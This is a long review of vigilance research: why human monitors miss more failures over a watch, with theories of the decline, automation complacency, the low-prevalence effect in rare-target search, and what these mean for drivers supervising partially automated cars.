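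See's figures are also less useful for planning a watch because they are scaled by variability and can't be converted into a number of missed signals. Teichner's percentages are cruder but can be used directly. An assessor can still use the two features of the taxonomy to judge how demanding a task is, without assuming that the decline will be in sensitivity.

### Whether the decline occurs at work

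According to Broadbent, after Mackworth reported the first results, the Royal Air Force examined when in their watches operators had detected submarines and found a similar rapid drop. These operators' mistakes could cost lives, so they had more reason to keep trying than volunteers watching a dull pointer. The evidence is impressive but imperfect, because the records could list only the submarines that operators found, and crews may have come across fewer of them later in a flight.

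A 1989 study by Johnson and McMenemy had better control over the targets. US soldiers stood in a foxhole position for three hours, watched a realistic scene for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops, and fired a rifle simulator when they saw one. They took longer to detect the targets as time went on, and Johnson and McMenemy suggested limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Evidence also comes from industry, which supplied about half of the 30 or so newer studies behind Swets's 1977 finding of a stricter criterion.

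*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) compared students doing a reaction-time test with ten professional air traffic controllers who supervised a mostly automated simulation for 45 minutes. The pattern of brain activity that accompanied falling vigilance in the students also distinguished higher from lower vigilance in the controllers, with up to 84% accuracy. The groups were small, and brain activity is evidence of alertness, which is only indirectly related to how many failures a controller would miss.

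The main exceptions come from complex displays. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* describes a research programme led by Jack Adams, in which people watched displays of letters and numbers, like those in semi-automatic control systems, for two and a half to three hours. The signal could appear at any of 6 to 36 places. National Academies Press reports that detection in this group's experiments declined little or not at all, but people missed many signals throughout. Elliott also found steady but poor detection when people listened for faint sounds. They didn't get worse, but from the start they needed much louder sounds than people who were expecting a signal.

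Complexity doesn't reliably prevent a decline, either. The decline was worse with Jerison's three displays, and Loeb and colleagues found that adding mental demands helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returned. Practice may explain some of the exceptions. Detection held steady after Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials, until they recognised the signals automatically, but few backup operators will see several hundred examples of the failure they need to detect.

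In most of these experiments, people had nothing to do except watch. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people follow a moving target in a driving simulator while responding to some symbols and ignoring others. Performance declined over about 12 minutes, but the decline began at different times on different measures, especially when symbols came quickly. Someone who used only one measure could therefore miss the decline. The participants steered throughout, so they are a better model of a busy operator than of a driver whose car steers itself.

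The decline is therefore real outside the laboratory, but its size in one job is a poor guide to its size in another.

### Classifying a particular task

An assessor can still make a reasonable first estimate from the task itself:

1. Write down the failure the person must detect and the ordinary events they could mistake it for.
2. Check whether the monitor can see what "normal" looks like at the same moment, or has to remember it.
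3. Count the events that need examining each minute. More than about 24 is a high rate.
4. Time how long the failure remains visible. In one of Fraser's experiments, detection declined when each image lasted one second but not when it lasted more than two. Adams found no reliable effect of this kind, although he compared different groups of people, which makes such an effect harder to find.
5. Count the places where the failure can appear. Mackworth's radar echoes lasted four seconds and people still missed more of them over time. Broadbent's explanation is that they had a large area to search and could look at any one point only part of the time.
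6. Choose a provisional curve, and replace it with measurements from the job as soon as possible.

For a moderately demanding task, Teichner's average is a sensible provisional curve. A monitor who starts at 90% would be at 85% after 15 minutes and at 80% from 35 minutes onward. If detection changes steadily between those points and a failure is equally likely at any moment, the monitor would catch about 85% of failures in a half-hour watch and 81% in a two-hour watch. Starting 5 points lower would reduce detection more than extending the watch from half an hour to two hours. For a task with brief signals, a high event rate and a standard the monitor must remember, a fall from 95% to 70% over the same 35 minutes is a more cautious assumption. The monitor would then catch about 83% of failures in half an hour and 73% in two hours.

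A control-room operator might watch 12 pressure readings that refresh every ten seconds. The comparison is simultaneous if the normal range is marked next to each reading, and successive if the operator has to remember the ranges. The event rate is 6 a minute if the operator takes in the whole panel at a glance, but 72 if they have to check each reading separately.

How long the failure lasts probably matters more here. If the pressure rises and stays high, the task resembles one of Broadbent's, in which people watched twenty dials and acted when any of them showed a dangerous reading. The reading stayed on the dial until they responded, and they were no slower at the end of the watch than at the beginning. The assessor can therefore expect little decline and should concentrate on how quickly the operator notices the rise. If a pressure spike disappears at the next refresh, the assessor should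 use the cautious curve, because the ranges are unmarked and there are 72 readings a minute.

The view of the road is harder to classify. A driver supervising a partially automated car that may fail to brake for a stopped vehicle has to remember how the car usually brakes to recognise that it is braking too late. This makes the comparison successive, although it looks simultaneous because the stopped vehicle is in plain view. In San Antonio, the stopped Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds, far longer than signals last in most experiments. But for much of that time, a car that was going to brake normally might have behaved in the same way.

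The event rate has no definite value, because a road doesn't present separate events. The assessor could count vehicles, bends or seconds and get a different cell of the taxonomy each time. Teichner had the same trouble with the sweeping clock hand. The hand moves continuously between pauses, so counting the non-signals requires dividing the time into arbitrary units.

The taxonomy also assumes that people know exactly what to look for. A driver may have to notice a stopped car, a missed lane closure or a swerve toward a barrier, and may never have seen any of them. Signals in Mackworth's experiments came every couple of minutes on average, whereas a car may go months without a serious failure. And the taxonomy doesn't cover drivers who have stopped looking at the road.

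For road monitoring, it is safer to measure the decline in detection than to derive it. A test in a simulator or on a closed track should last at least 40 minutes to include the period when most of the decline usually occurs. The tester should score detection in blocks of about five minutes and pool the results from a group of drivers, because at Mackworth's signal rate each driver would get only about three signals per block.

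## Why attention declines, and what each explanation recommends

Signal detection analysis can show that a monitor has become reluctant to report failures or has begun to lapse, but not why. Anyone planning a watch needs to know the reason, because a worn-out monitor needs rest, while a bored one may need more to do.

### Falling arousal

The simplest explanation is that monotony gradually lowers arousal. *Models of sustained attention* (Esterman and Rothlein, 2019) describes a version based on the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that releases noradrenaline. At moderate levels of activity, these cells strengthen the brain's response to important events and reduce background noise. The brain responds weakly to a signal when their activity is too low and the person disengages from the task, or when it is too high and the person becomes distractible.

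The best evidence that low arousal causes the decline comes from experiments that raise arousal directly. Benzedrine kept detection steady for two hours in Norman Mackworth's experiments, and the threat of an electric shock made people's attention steadier in a more recent one. Klein and Feltmate note that caffeine also reduces the decline in jumping spiders. But a stimulant could help even if low arousal didn't cause the decline.

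Direct measurements of arousal are harder to reconcile with this account. Davies and Parasuraman pointed out in 1982 that heart rate and skin conductance did not reliably track vigilance. *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (Martin, 2022) found that the pupil's brief response to task events reflected declining performance, but its baseline size, a common index of general arousal, did not.

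### Depletion of a limited resource

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews are the best-known defenders of the view that monitoring is hard mental work. On this view, each event requires a decision that draws on a limited supply of attention. Continuous monitoring uses up that supply faster than it can recover, so the person gradually has less attention for each event and misses more signals.

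In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) tested this with 521 students, who watched a screen for small ovals that appeared slightly farther from the centre than usual. After about three and a half minutes, each group spent just under two minutes on a different activity, then resumed watching.

| Activity during the interruption | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Resting, with a countdown | +0.053 | −12 ms |
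| Matching letters from memory | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Watching for one letter among similar ones | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Matching dot positions from memory | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| Continuing the watch | −0.043 | +41 ms |

If attention is a set of specific resources, people should recover most when the interruption uses few of the resources that the watch uses. Helton and Russell therefore predicted that rest would help most, letter memory second most, and continuing the watch least, but they did not predict the order of the other two conditions. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders of the five conditions fit this prediction, and the results on both measures matched one of them.

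The result is less striking than those odds suggest. Several theories give reason to expect rest to come first and continuing to come last. With those two places fixed, the other three activities would fit the prediction by chance one time in three. A′ can also fall when only the criterion has changed.

Sudden recoveries are the hardest results to explain by depletion, because a new incentive can't restore a mental resource that has run out. *Recent theoretical, neural, and clinical advances in sustained attention research* (Fortenbaugh, DeGutis and Esterman, 2017) describes an experiment in which people did a demanding memory task for two hours. Their accuracy and their pupils' responses declined. The experimenters then told them that they could finish sooner if they did well, and both measures returned to their early levels.

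A defender of the resource explanation could reply that people keep a reserve. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss a proposal that glycogen, a form of sugar stored in the brain, fuels short bursts of effort when the task seems worth it, but they think the proposal needs more evidence. Until someone can measure the resource independently, a theorist can explain almost any decline by saying that it ran low.

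### Underload and mindlessness

Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues proposed nearly the opposite in the late 1990s. They argued that a repetitive task needs little deliberate control, so people gradually stop exerting any. Their responses become routine, and when a signal comes, they treat it like everything else. The researchers designed the SART, with its constant key presses, to encourage this.

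The link between SART errors and everyday absent-mindedness is weaker support for them than it seemed, because in an earlier study by Grubb and colleagues, absent-minded people did as well as others on a traditional vigilance task, though they found it more demanding. Better support comes from experiments in which people performed better when the task was more varied or engaging, even though they had more to process. In one study by members of Hemmerich's group, performance declined markedly under low and high mental load but not under intermediate load. The group has not always been able to reproduce this result.

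### Too demanding or too undemanding

If monitoring is mindless, it should feel easy. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested this with 64 students, who inspected images of electronic parts for 50 minutes. Half pressed a key for each defective part. The others pressed for each good part and did not press for defects, as in the SART, which should have made them more mindless. Some students in each group then rated their workload on a NASA questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and the rest answered questions about stress.

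The two groups gave almost identical workload ratings, near the upper end of the scale. Other students, who sorted playing cards in time to a metronome, gave much lower ratings. Both groups of inspectors were more distressed and less engaged than the general population, and they worried more about their performance after the watch than before it.

These ratings show that monitoring feels demanding, but they don't show that a resource has run out. Forcing oneself to attend to something dull can also feel like hard work, and underload theories would also predict low engagement. The comparison with the card sorters also partly reflects how long each group worked, since the card sorters worked for only four minutes.

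Experiments on working memory, which holds information in mind for short periods, test depletion more directly. If watching and remembering draw on the same supply, adding something to remember should make detection decline faster. Caggiano and Parasuraman found that detection declined during a spatial monitoring task when people also had to remember locations, but not when they had to remember verbal material. Helton and Russell later found that either kind of memory load made the decline worse, while another study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite found no effect.

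Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, had 30 adults compare two lines with each other in one session and with a remembered length in another. Accuracy fell from about 91% to 89% after the first quarter, with no significant difference between the tasks. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, false alarms were more frequent when people did not need to remember a length. If a memory load makes people miss more signals, that shows that remembering and monitoring compete at that moment, but it supports depletion only if the load also makes performance decline faster.

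Depletion theorists have also looked for signs of the depleted resource in the brain's blood supply. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) reviews experiments that used ultrasound to measure how fast blood flowed through an artery on each side of the brain. During a 30-minute watch, blood flow slowed as people detected fewer signals. It stayed steady in people who looked at the same display with no task to do, so sitting still for half an hour did not cause the slowing.

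In a 40-minute simulation of air traffic control, a recorded voice alerted some people shortly before two aircraft were on a collision course. Detection of these collision courses held steady when the alerts were always reliable. When the aircraft were faint, blood flow on the right side of the brain fell least with always-reliable alerts and most with no alerts. When the aircraft were easy to see, the alerts made no difference to blood flow.

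But in a 12-minute task, detection fell while blood flow and blood oxygen stayed steady, so detection can decline without slower blood flow. Even when detection and blood flow fall together, the measurements can't distinguish depletion from reduced effort, because brain activity also drops when people stop trying.

The two camps may be describing the same experience, since each decision in a watch can be easy while the watch as a whole is hard to sustain. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements in the Magnitude of the Vigilance Decrement* similarly attributes the difficulty to maintaining attention on something monotonous rather than to the task's complexity.

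### Mind-wandering and weakening control

In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015), David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek tried to reconcile the two sides. They assume that the total amount of attention stays constant and that the mind wanders by default. Executive control, the ability to direct one's thoughts toward a goal, keeps enough attention on the task. As control weakens, more attention goes to unrelated thoughts.

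Suppose a task needs 60% of a monitor's attention. Early on, the monitor gives it 75% and can daydream with the rest without missing signals. An hour later, the monitor can keep only 50% on the task and starts to miss them, although their total attention hasn't changed.

Researchers study mind-wandering with thought probes, which interrupt people at intervals to ask whether they were thinking about the task. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports that errors and mind-wandering reports usually rise together. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the same link in a large military sample during a 20-minute SART. Such studies can show when people's thoughts leave the task, but not whether this causes the errors. The probes also break up the monotony, and Helton and Russell warn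 that they may trigger off-task thoughts.

A more direct test is to measure executive control during the watch. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that vigilance and executive control declined together. Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation as relatively small and cite another study in which control did not decline. The theory is also vague about why control should weaken if attention doesn't run out. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people adopt less effortful strategies as they get used to signals being rare.

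Some mind-wandering is intentional. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance tasks* describes a study by Paul Seli and colleagues in which people let their minds wander intentionally more often in an easy task and unintentionally more often in a hard one. A later study found more of both kinds in the easy task. If the earlier pattern is right, underload and overload can both increase mind-wandering, but of different kinds.

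### Opportunity cost

People sometimes let their minds wander on purpose, which suggests that part of the decline is a choice. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that people continually compare the value of their current task with that of other things they could do or think about, often without realising it. In their model, the alternatives become relatively more attractive as a watch goes on, and the person feels this as growing effort and gives the task less attention. A related idea, strategic resting, is that monitors save effort when the task allows it. Seli (2018) found that people adjust their mind-wandering in anticipation of changes in a task's demands.

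The strongest evidence comes from two experiments that Fortenbaugh and colleagues describe. People had to press a key when they saw a city scene but not when they saw an occasional mountain. In one experiment, they earned small rewards along the way and performed better overall, but their performance still declined as usual. In the other, they could win $18 by correctly not pressing the key for one particular mountain, but had to wait until the end of the ten-minute run for the reward. Their performance did not decline.

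The model works less well for people who already have strong reasons to pay attention. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which sensitivity did not fall among people reading mammograms, where a miss could lead to a death. But lives were also at stake for the Royal Air Force's submarine hunters, and their detections seem to have dropped quickly. The model also doesn't obviously explain why remembering dot positions should be a less refreshing interruption than remembering letters.

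### Expectancy

James Deese suggested in 1955 that monitors predict how often signals will come by continually averaging what they have seen. Angus Craig later developed this into an account based on probability matching, the tendency to report signals about as often as they occur. People start a watch expecting too many signals, perhaps because the practice session contained more, so they report too often at first. As they learn how rare signals are, they become stricter about what they report and miss more signals.

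Suppose the engineer in the prototype car meets 20 planted failures and 400 ordinary encounters. With 90% hits and 5% false alarms, the engineer would make 18 correct reports and 20 mistaken ones, nearly twice as many reports as there were failures. If the engineer adopted a stricter criterion and the rates fell to 75% and 1.2%, there would be 15 correct reports and about 5 mistaken ones. The total would then roughly match the number of failures, but the engineer would miss 5 failures instead of 2.

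Klein and Feltmate report that Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this pattern. An experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun also fits the pattern. People saw a row of six disks every two seconds, and in 2% to 36% of trials one disk was slightly larger. They made more hits and false alarms when these signals were more common. Their criterion became stricter over time, especially when signals were rare, but their sensitivity didn't change.

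Expectancy can't explain why someone would miss an obvious signal. It also doesn't easily explain Mackworth's experiment in which people's detection declined even though they knew more signals were coming. And many monitors rarely raise false alarms. Someone who catches 85% of signals and raises no false alarms reports fewer signals than occur, so matching their reports to the signal rate should make them report more often over time.

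### Choosing a remedy

A supervisor whose monitors miss more failures after half an hour would get quite different advice from each theory.

| If the main cause is | Change to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Falling arousal | Better sleep before the shift, or a stimulant such as caffeine | An already tense monitor may become distractible |
| Depletion | Rest breaks, clearer signals and reliable cues | A rested monitor may still be reluctant to report |
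| Underload | A side task or more variety | The side task competes with the watch |
| Weakening control | Prompts that bring attention back to the task | Frequent prompts become routine |
| Opportunity cost | Rewards for good monitoring through to the end | The improvement may be brief |
| Expectancy | More signals, such as planted failures | More false alarms |

If mindlessness were the cause of declining attention, designers could give the person monitoring more to do. Grier and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic when they argued that designers could do little except automate the job fully or punish inattention. Later evidence from workplaces helps in judging which of these changes are worth making.

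Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation is enough, because each is partly true and several causes often operate at once. This fits the evidence well, since rest, stimulants, rewards and feedback can all help, and no theory easily explains why all of them do. Rann and Almor reached a similar view after a driving-simulator experiment whose results gave some support to overload, underload and opportunity cost. But if any mixture of causes is possible, almost any result will fit, so a supervisor can't use this conclusion to decide what to try first.

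Results from a detection test can narrow the choice of explanation. Expectancy mainly explains a stricter criterion, while mind-wandering and opportunity cost more naturally explain lapses. Depletion could also explain lapses, but it most naturally explains a loss of sensitivity, which the recent experiments mostly did not find. Planted failures with feedback therefore remain the first remedy for a stricter criterion. If lapses have increased, rest, activity and incentives are all plausible remedies.

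Separating those three theories would take an experiment in which they predict different outcomes. People could watch for 40 minutes, with signals of varying strength so that researchers can measure lapses separately. The researchers would then randomly assign them to five groups. One group would carry on as before, one would rest for five minutes, one would do an absorbing but unrelated task for five minutes, one would get more frequent signals for five minutes, and one would carry on after hearing that accurate monitoring to the end will earn a large reward. The reward should depend on false alarms as well as misses, so that people can't win it simply by reporting more signals.

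If depletion is the main cause, rest should reduce lapses most, and the reward should help only briefly, if at all. If the main cause is underload, the absorbing task should help at least as much as rest. If it is opportunity cost, the reward should keep lapses low without any break. If it is expectancy, more signals should make people more willing to report one but leave lapses unchanged. All participants would need to keep monitoring for at least another 40 minutes, because Mackworth's telephone call restored detection for only about half an hour.

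Supporters of each theory should write down their predictions beforehand, including the size and duration of each effect. Adding a group that gets both the rest and the reward would help show whether the two remedies act on separate causes. Repeating the experiment with an easy task and a demanding one would test Klein and Feltmate's view that the mixture of causes varies with the situation.

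## Allowing for automation that almost never fails

People in laboratory monitoring tasks see signals far more often than backup operators do. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three classic curves of declining detection, all from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, and people at Norman Mackworth's clock saw 24 an hour. A driver who uses partial automation for an hour a day, in a car that makes one serious error every six months, would wait about 180 hours for a single signal. In the same time, Mackworth's clock would have shown more than 4,300 signals.

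Over those hours the driver learns that the car drives reliably, and may look at the road less. When something looks odd, the driver may also need more evidence before deciding that the car won't handle it. A detection rate measured in a laboratory includes little of either effect, so an assessor who applies it unchanged will probably overestimate how well the driver will do.

### Reliable automation and reduced checking

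*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that such reduced checking, or automation complacency, harms performance. Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

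For some people, the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, the share switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine had become much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. They detected about 33% of them on average, compared with 82% for people whose routine kept changing.

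Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, so participants had no good reason to think it infallible. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability. Complacency in this sense occurs only when people have a competing task. A driver supervising a car has no other driving to do, but usually has a phone or a navigation display that can compete for attention.

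Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real monitoring work by letting the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. Each person provides only one result, caught or missed, because after the first failure they are no longer unsuspecting. With only 20 people, chance alone moves the group's detection rate by roughly 10 percentage points. Such experiments can show that late failures are missed more often, but they give only a rough detection rate.

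### Rare targets in visual search

Visual search experiments can measure the effect of rarity more precisely, because a search takes seconds and one person can do a thousand of them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

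Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got almost the same result when people looked for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. People missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when one display in ten did, and 31% when one in fifty did. The experimenters had warned everyone that tools would be rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically.

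Experts can also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, in which readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Gur and colleagues had earlier found that the prevalence of disease did not significantly affect how accurately radiologists detected it. Fleck and Mitroff thought this was because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, too long for the hasty errors found in Fleck and Mitroff's own experiment, but that doesn't explain why readers in the later study missed more cancers in the clinic.

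People may miss much rarer targets far more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a game about airport security. The game had 78 illegal items, and 30 of them appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the gap may come from practice, since players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, just as a backup operator has few chances to learn what an unusual failure looks like.

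The best summary of the laboratory evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies reported bigger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The meta-analysis also omits more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons, because the original papers gave too little data.

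The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies overstate the effect in jobs such as baggage screening, where feedback is scarce. The argument applies less well to drivers. Each time a driver decides not to brake and the car slows by itself, the driver learns within seconds that doing nothing was right.

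### Rare hazards on the road

*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) used data from five earlier online experiments to test whether drivers notice alarming hazards, such as a stopped car in their lane, even when hazards are rare. Licensed drivers watched dashboard clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each showed a hazard that required immediate action. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in another. A separate group of 48 drivers had rated how dangerous each clip looked.

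The table shows how much the miss rate rose when hazards became rare. In both experiments, participants received feedback after every clip, but in one they could correct their answer before receiving the feedback.

| Hazards, by rated danger | Rise in misses, answer final | Rise in misses, answer correctable |
|---|---|---|
| Least dangerous quarter | 32 points | 37 points |
| Second quarter | 20 points | 26 points |
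| Third quarter | 21 points | 18 points |
| Most dangerous quarter | 12 points | 6 points |

When hazards became rare, the miss rate rose least for the most dangerous ones. But people had rarely missed those when hazards were common, so even this rise at least doubled the rate.

Song and Wolfe also compared sessions with hazards in 10% and 1% of clips. The overall shift was about as large, but each participant saw only about six hazards in the 1% session, too few for firm conclusions about each level of danger. Without feedback, the shift was less than half as large but still present. Caruso and colleagues say the same work showed the effect only with feedback, which is true of the separate quarters but not of the data as a whole.

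### Criterion, early quitting and motor error

People could miss rare targets because they demand stronger evidence, because they stop searching too soon, or because they give the usual answer before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff designed their experiment to isolate the last kind of error, a motor error. Half of their 20 participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. This group missed 8% of common tools and 27% of the rarest before corrections, and 4% and 10% after. They had evidently seen many of the tools they first missed but pressed the wrong key.

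Fleck and Mitroff's data are too weak to support their conclusion that rarity does not affect errors when people can correct them. Misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and each of the ten people in the correction group saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) disputed the conclusion in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. The results from the road clips support them. The chance to correct an answer barely changed the overall shift and made a noticeable difference only for the most dangerous hazards, which people presumably recognised most easily.

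People answer faster when targets are rare, which suggests that they miss targets because they quit searching too early. In Fleck and Mitroff's data, responses just before a missed target were 231 milliseconds faster than those just before a detected one. But slowing people down helps less than it should if early quitting is the cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect. Neither enforcing slower responses nor having two people search together improved detection. Only bursts of common targets with feedback improved it, and they also increased false alarms.

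People who monitor something continuously have no obvious moment to stop looking, but the rarity of a target still affects how well they detect it. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people watched for two kinds of target at once. They missed more of the rarer kind and responded more slowly to those they caught. Tiredness or general haste should have affected both kinds. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* likewise attributes misses in changing displays to how strongly an item must register before people respond to it. People who watched a road clip lasting a third of a second also had no chance to stop looking early.

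A stricter criterion is therefore the most relevant of the three mechanisms for someone supervising a machine. The motor errors in these experiments come from pressing "absent" hundreds of times, which a passive monitor doesn't do. A backup driver can still quit early in a sense, by glancing at the road, seeing nothing unusual and looking away.

### Complacency or sensible sampling

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as saying that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". Someone watching several things has to divide their attention, and it makes sense to look less often at whatever seldom goes wrong. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure is therefore evidence of complacency only if the person was also checking less often than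 they should have.

A simple model shows how much less checking can be justified. Suppose a control-room operator checks a system every T hours. Each check costs a in time taken from other work, failures occur f times an hour, and each hour of delay in finding one costs h. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so

cost per hour = a/T + f × h × T/2

The best interval between checks is T = √(2a/(f × h)). If failures become a hundred times rarer, this interval becomes ten times longer. If an operator should check every 5 minutes when the system fails every 10 hours, they should check every 50 minutes when it fails every 1,000 hours. Failures would then go unnoticed for 25 minutes on average instead of 2.5. An investigator might call that operator complacent, even though they checked at the best interval.

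Driving is different because the harm comes all at once. Suppose a driver has five seconds to see that the car isn't going to stop, and such failures happen once in 1,000 hours. The chance that one begins in any given five seconds is 1 in 720,000. If a crash counts as a loss of $10 million and looking would prevent it, each look is worth about $14. With one failure in 100,000 hours, each look is still worth 14 cents. Looking every five seconds is then worth $100 an hour, which is more than most people would pay to read their messages. Failures must therefore be extremely rare to justify a driver in looking away, even though a control-room operator can reasonably check much less often when they are merely rare.

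In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy in their model did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which fits complacency. But these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as the automation keeps working. Bagheri and Jamieson took the improvement as evidence against complacency. It is at least evidence that detection scores alone can't show whether people are complacent.

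Defenders of the concept responded by directly measuring how much people check. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. The researchers knew which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, and participants looked at too few of them, which shows that people often fail to verify a machine's output. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked more. Moray could still reply that complete verification isn't the best policy with an aid that is nearly always right, and that any sensible person would check more after seeing it fail.

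The results of Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment are hard for both sides to explain. If people adjusted their checking to the failure rate, those whose automation consistently missed nearly half of all malfunctions should have checked most. Instead, the main difference was between constant and changing reliability. A defender of sensible sampling could say that a changing system is worth checking because each check shows how well it is currently working. The good detection by people with no other task fits both accounts, because checking took no time away from other work.

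An experiment to distinguish sensible sampling from complacency would need to track where people look, tell them the true failure rate, and pay them known amounts for the other task and for catching failures. The researchers could then calculate the best checking interval and compare it with the interval people actually used. They should also raise the payment for catching failures partway through. People who sample sensibly would immediately check more often, whereas complacent people would keep checking at their habitual rate until a failure occurred. Anyone who looked directly at a failure and did nothing would have a different problem, such as a stricter criterion for responding.

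An assessor who only wants to predict detection doesn't need the result of this experiment, since both accounts predict that people will check a reliable machine less often. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy. Urging people who already check sensibly to be more careful is pointless unless something also makes checking easier or the consequences of a miss worse. The distinction also matters in crash investigations such as the one in San Antonio, where the NTSB cited complacency. By the calculation above, the driver's long look at the navigation display wasn't worth the risk, whether or not the system had an excellent record.

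### Drivers who supervise automated cars

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards the automation might miss. Detection fell steeply during the drive and responses slowed. Drivers also rated the task as demanding and stressful, much as people do after traditional vigilance tests. The researchers again found that detection declined when they varied how many vehicles appeared each minute and how many places drivers had to watch. They later found that detection declines more severely in automated than in manual driving.

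These experiments show that the vigilance decrement also occurs when people watch a road from a driver's seat. They don't measure the effect of rarity, because the researchers needed many hazards in each drive to plot a curve. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a 2026 experiment using road videos, has the same limitation. Its participants could encounter 100 collisions or near-collisions in an hour, so they expected to have to respond. The researchers therefore treat the participants' response times as an optimistic estimate of how drivers would behave on the road.

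In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) used a single surprise instead. They put 106 people in cars on a test track with automation that was highly reliable but needed supervision. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Some of them had received explicit instructions about the system's limits.

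These drivers had apparently seen the object and expected the car to deal with it. A driver can notice a hazard, such as a stopped vehicle, before noticing the failure, which is that the automation won't respond to it. Eye tracking can't distinguish a driver who knows they must act from one who is waiting for the car to brake. With 76 people, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. It could also be higher on public roads, where drivers have had months of trouble-free use instead of half an hour and aren't in an experiment.

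Road studies can follow people for longer, but they record where drivers look and what they do with their hands more easily than how they respond to failures. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 people for a month. Drivers with a system that both steered and controlled speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. Morando and colleagues (2021) examined 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot, the company's partial automation system. Drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, and did not compensate with longer looks ahead.

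Complacency would produce both results. But drivers choose when to use automation, often on easy roads, and may switch it off because something demands their attention. Traffic conditions could therefore explain some of the difference in Morando's data. The month-long trial is less open to this objection, because easy roads don't by themselves explain why the same drivers became more disengaged over time.

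### Adjusting a laboratory rate

To allow for rarity, an assessor can divide the chance of noticing a failure into two parts:

P(notices) = P(looks in time) × P(recognises the failure, having looked)

Complacency mostly makes people less likely to look, while the low-prevalence effect mostly makes them less likely to recognise the failure. The assessor should estimate the chance of looking from gaze recordings of people who have used the system for weeks.

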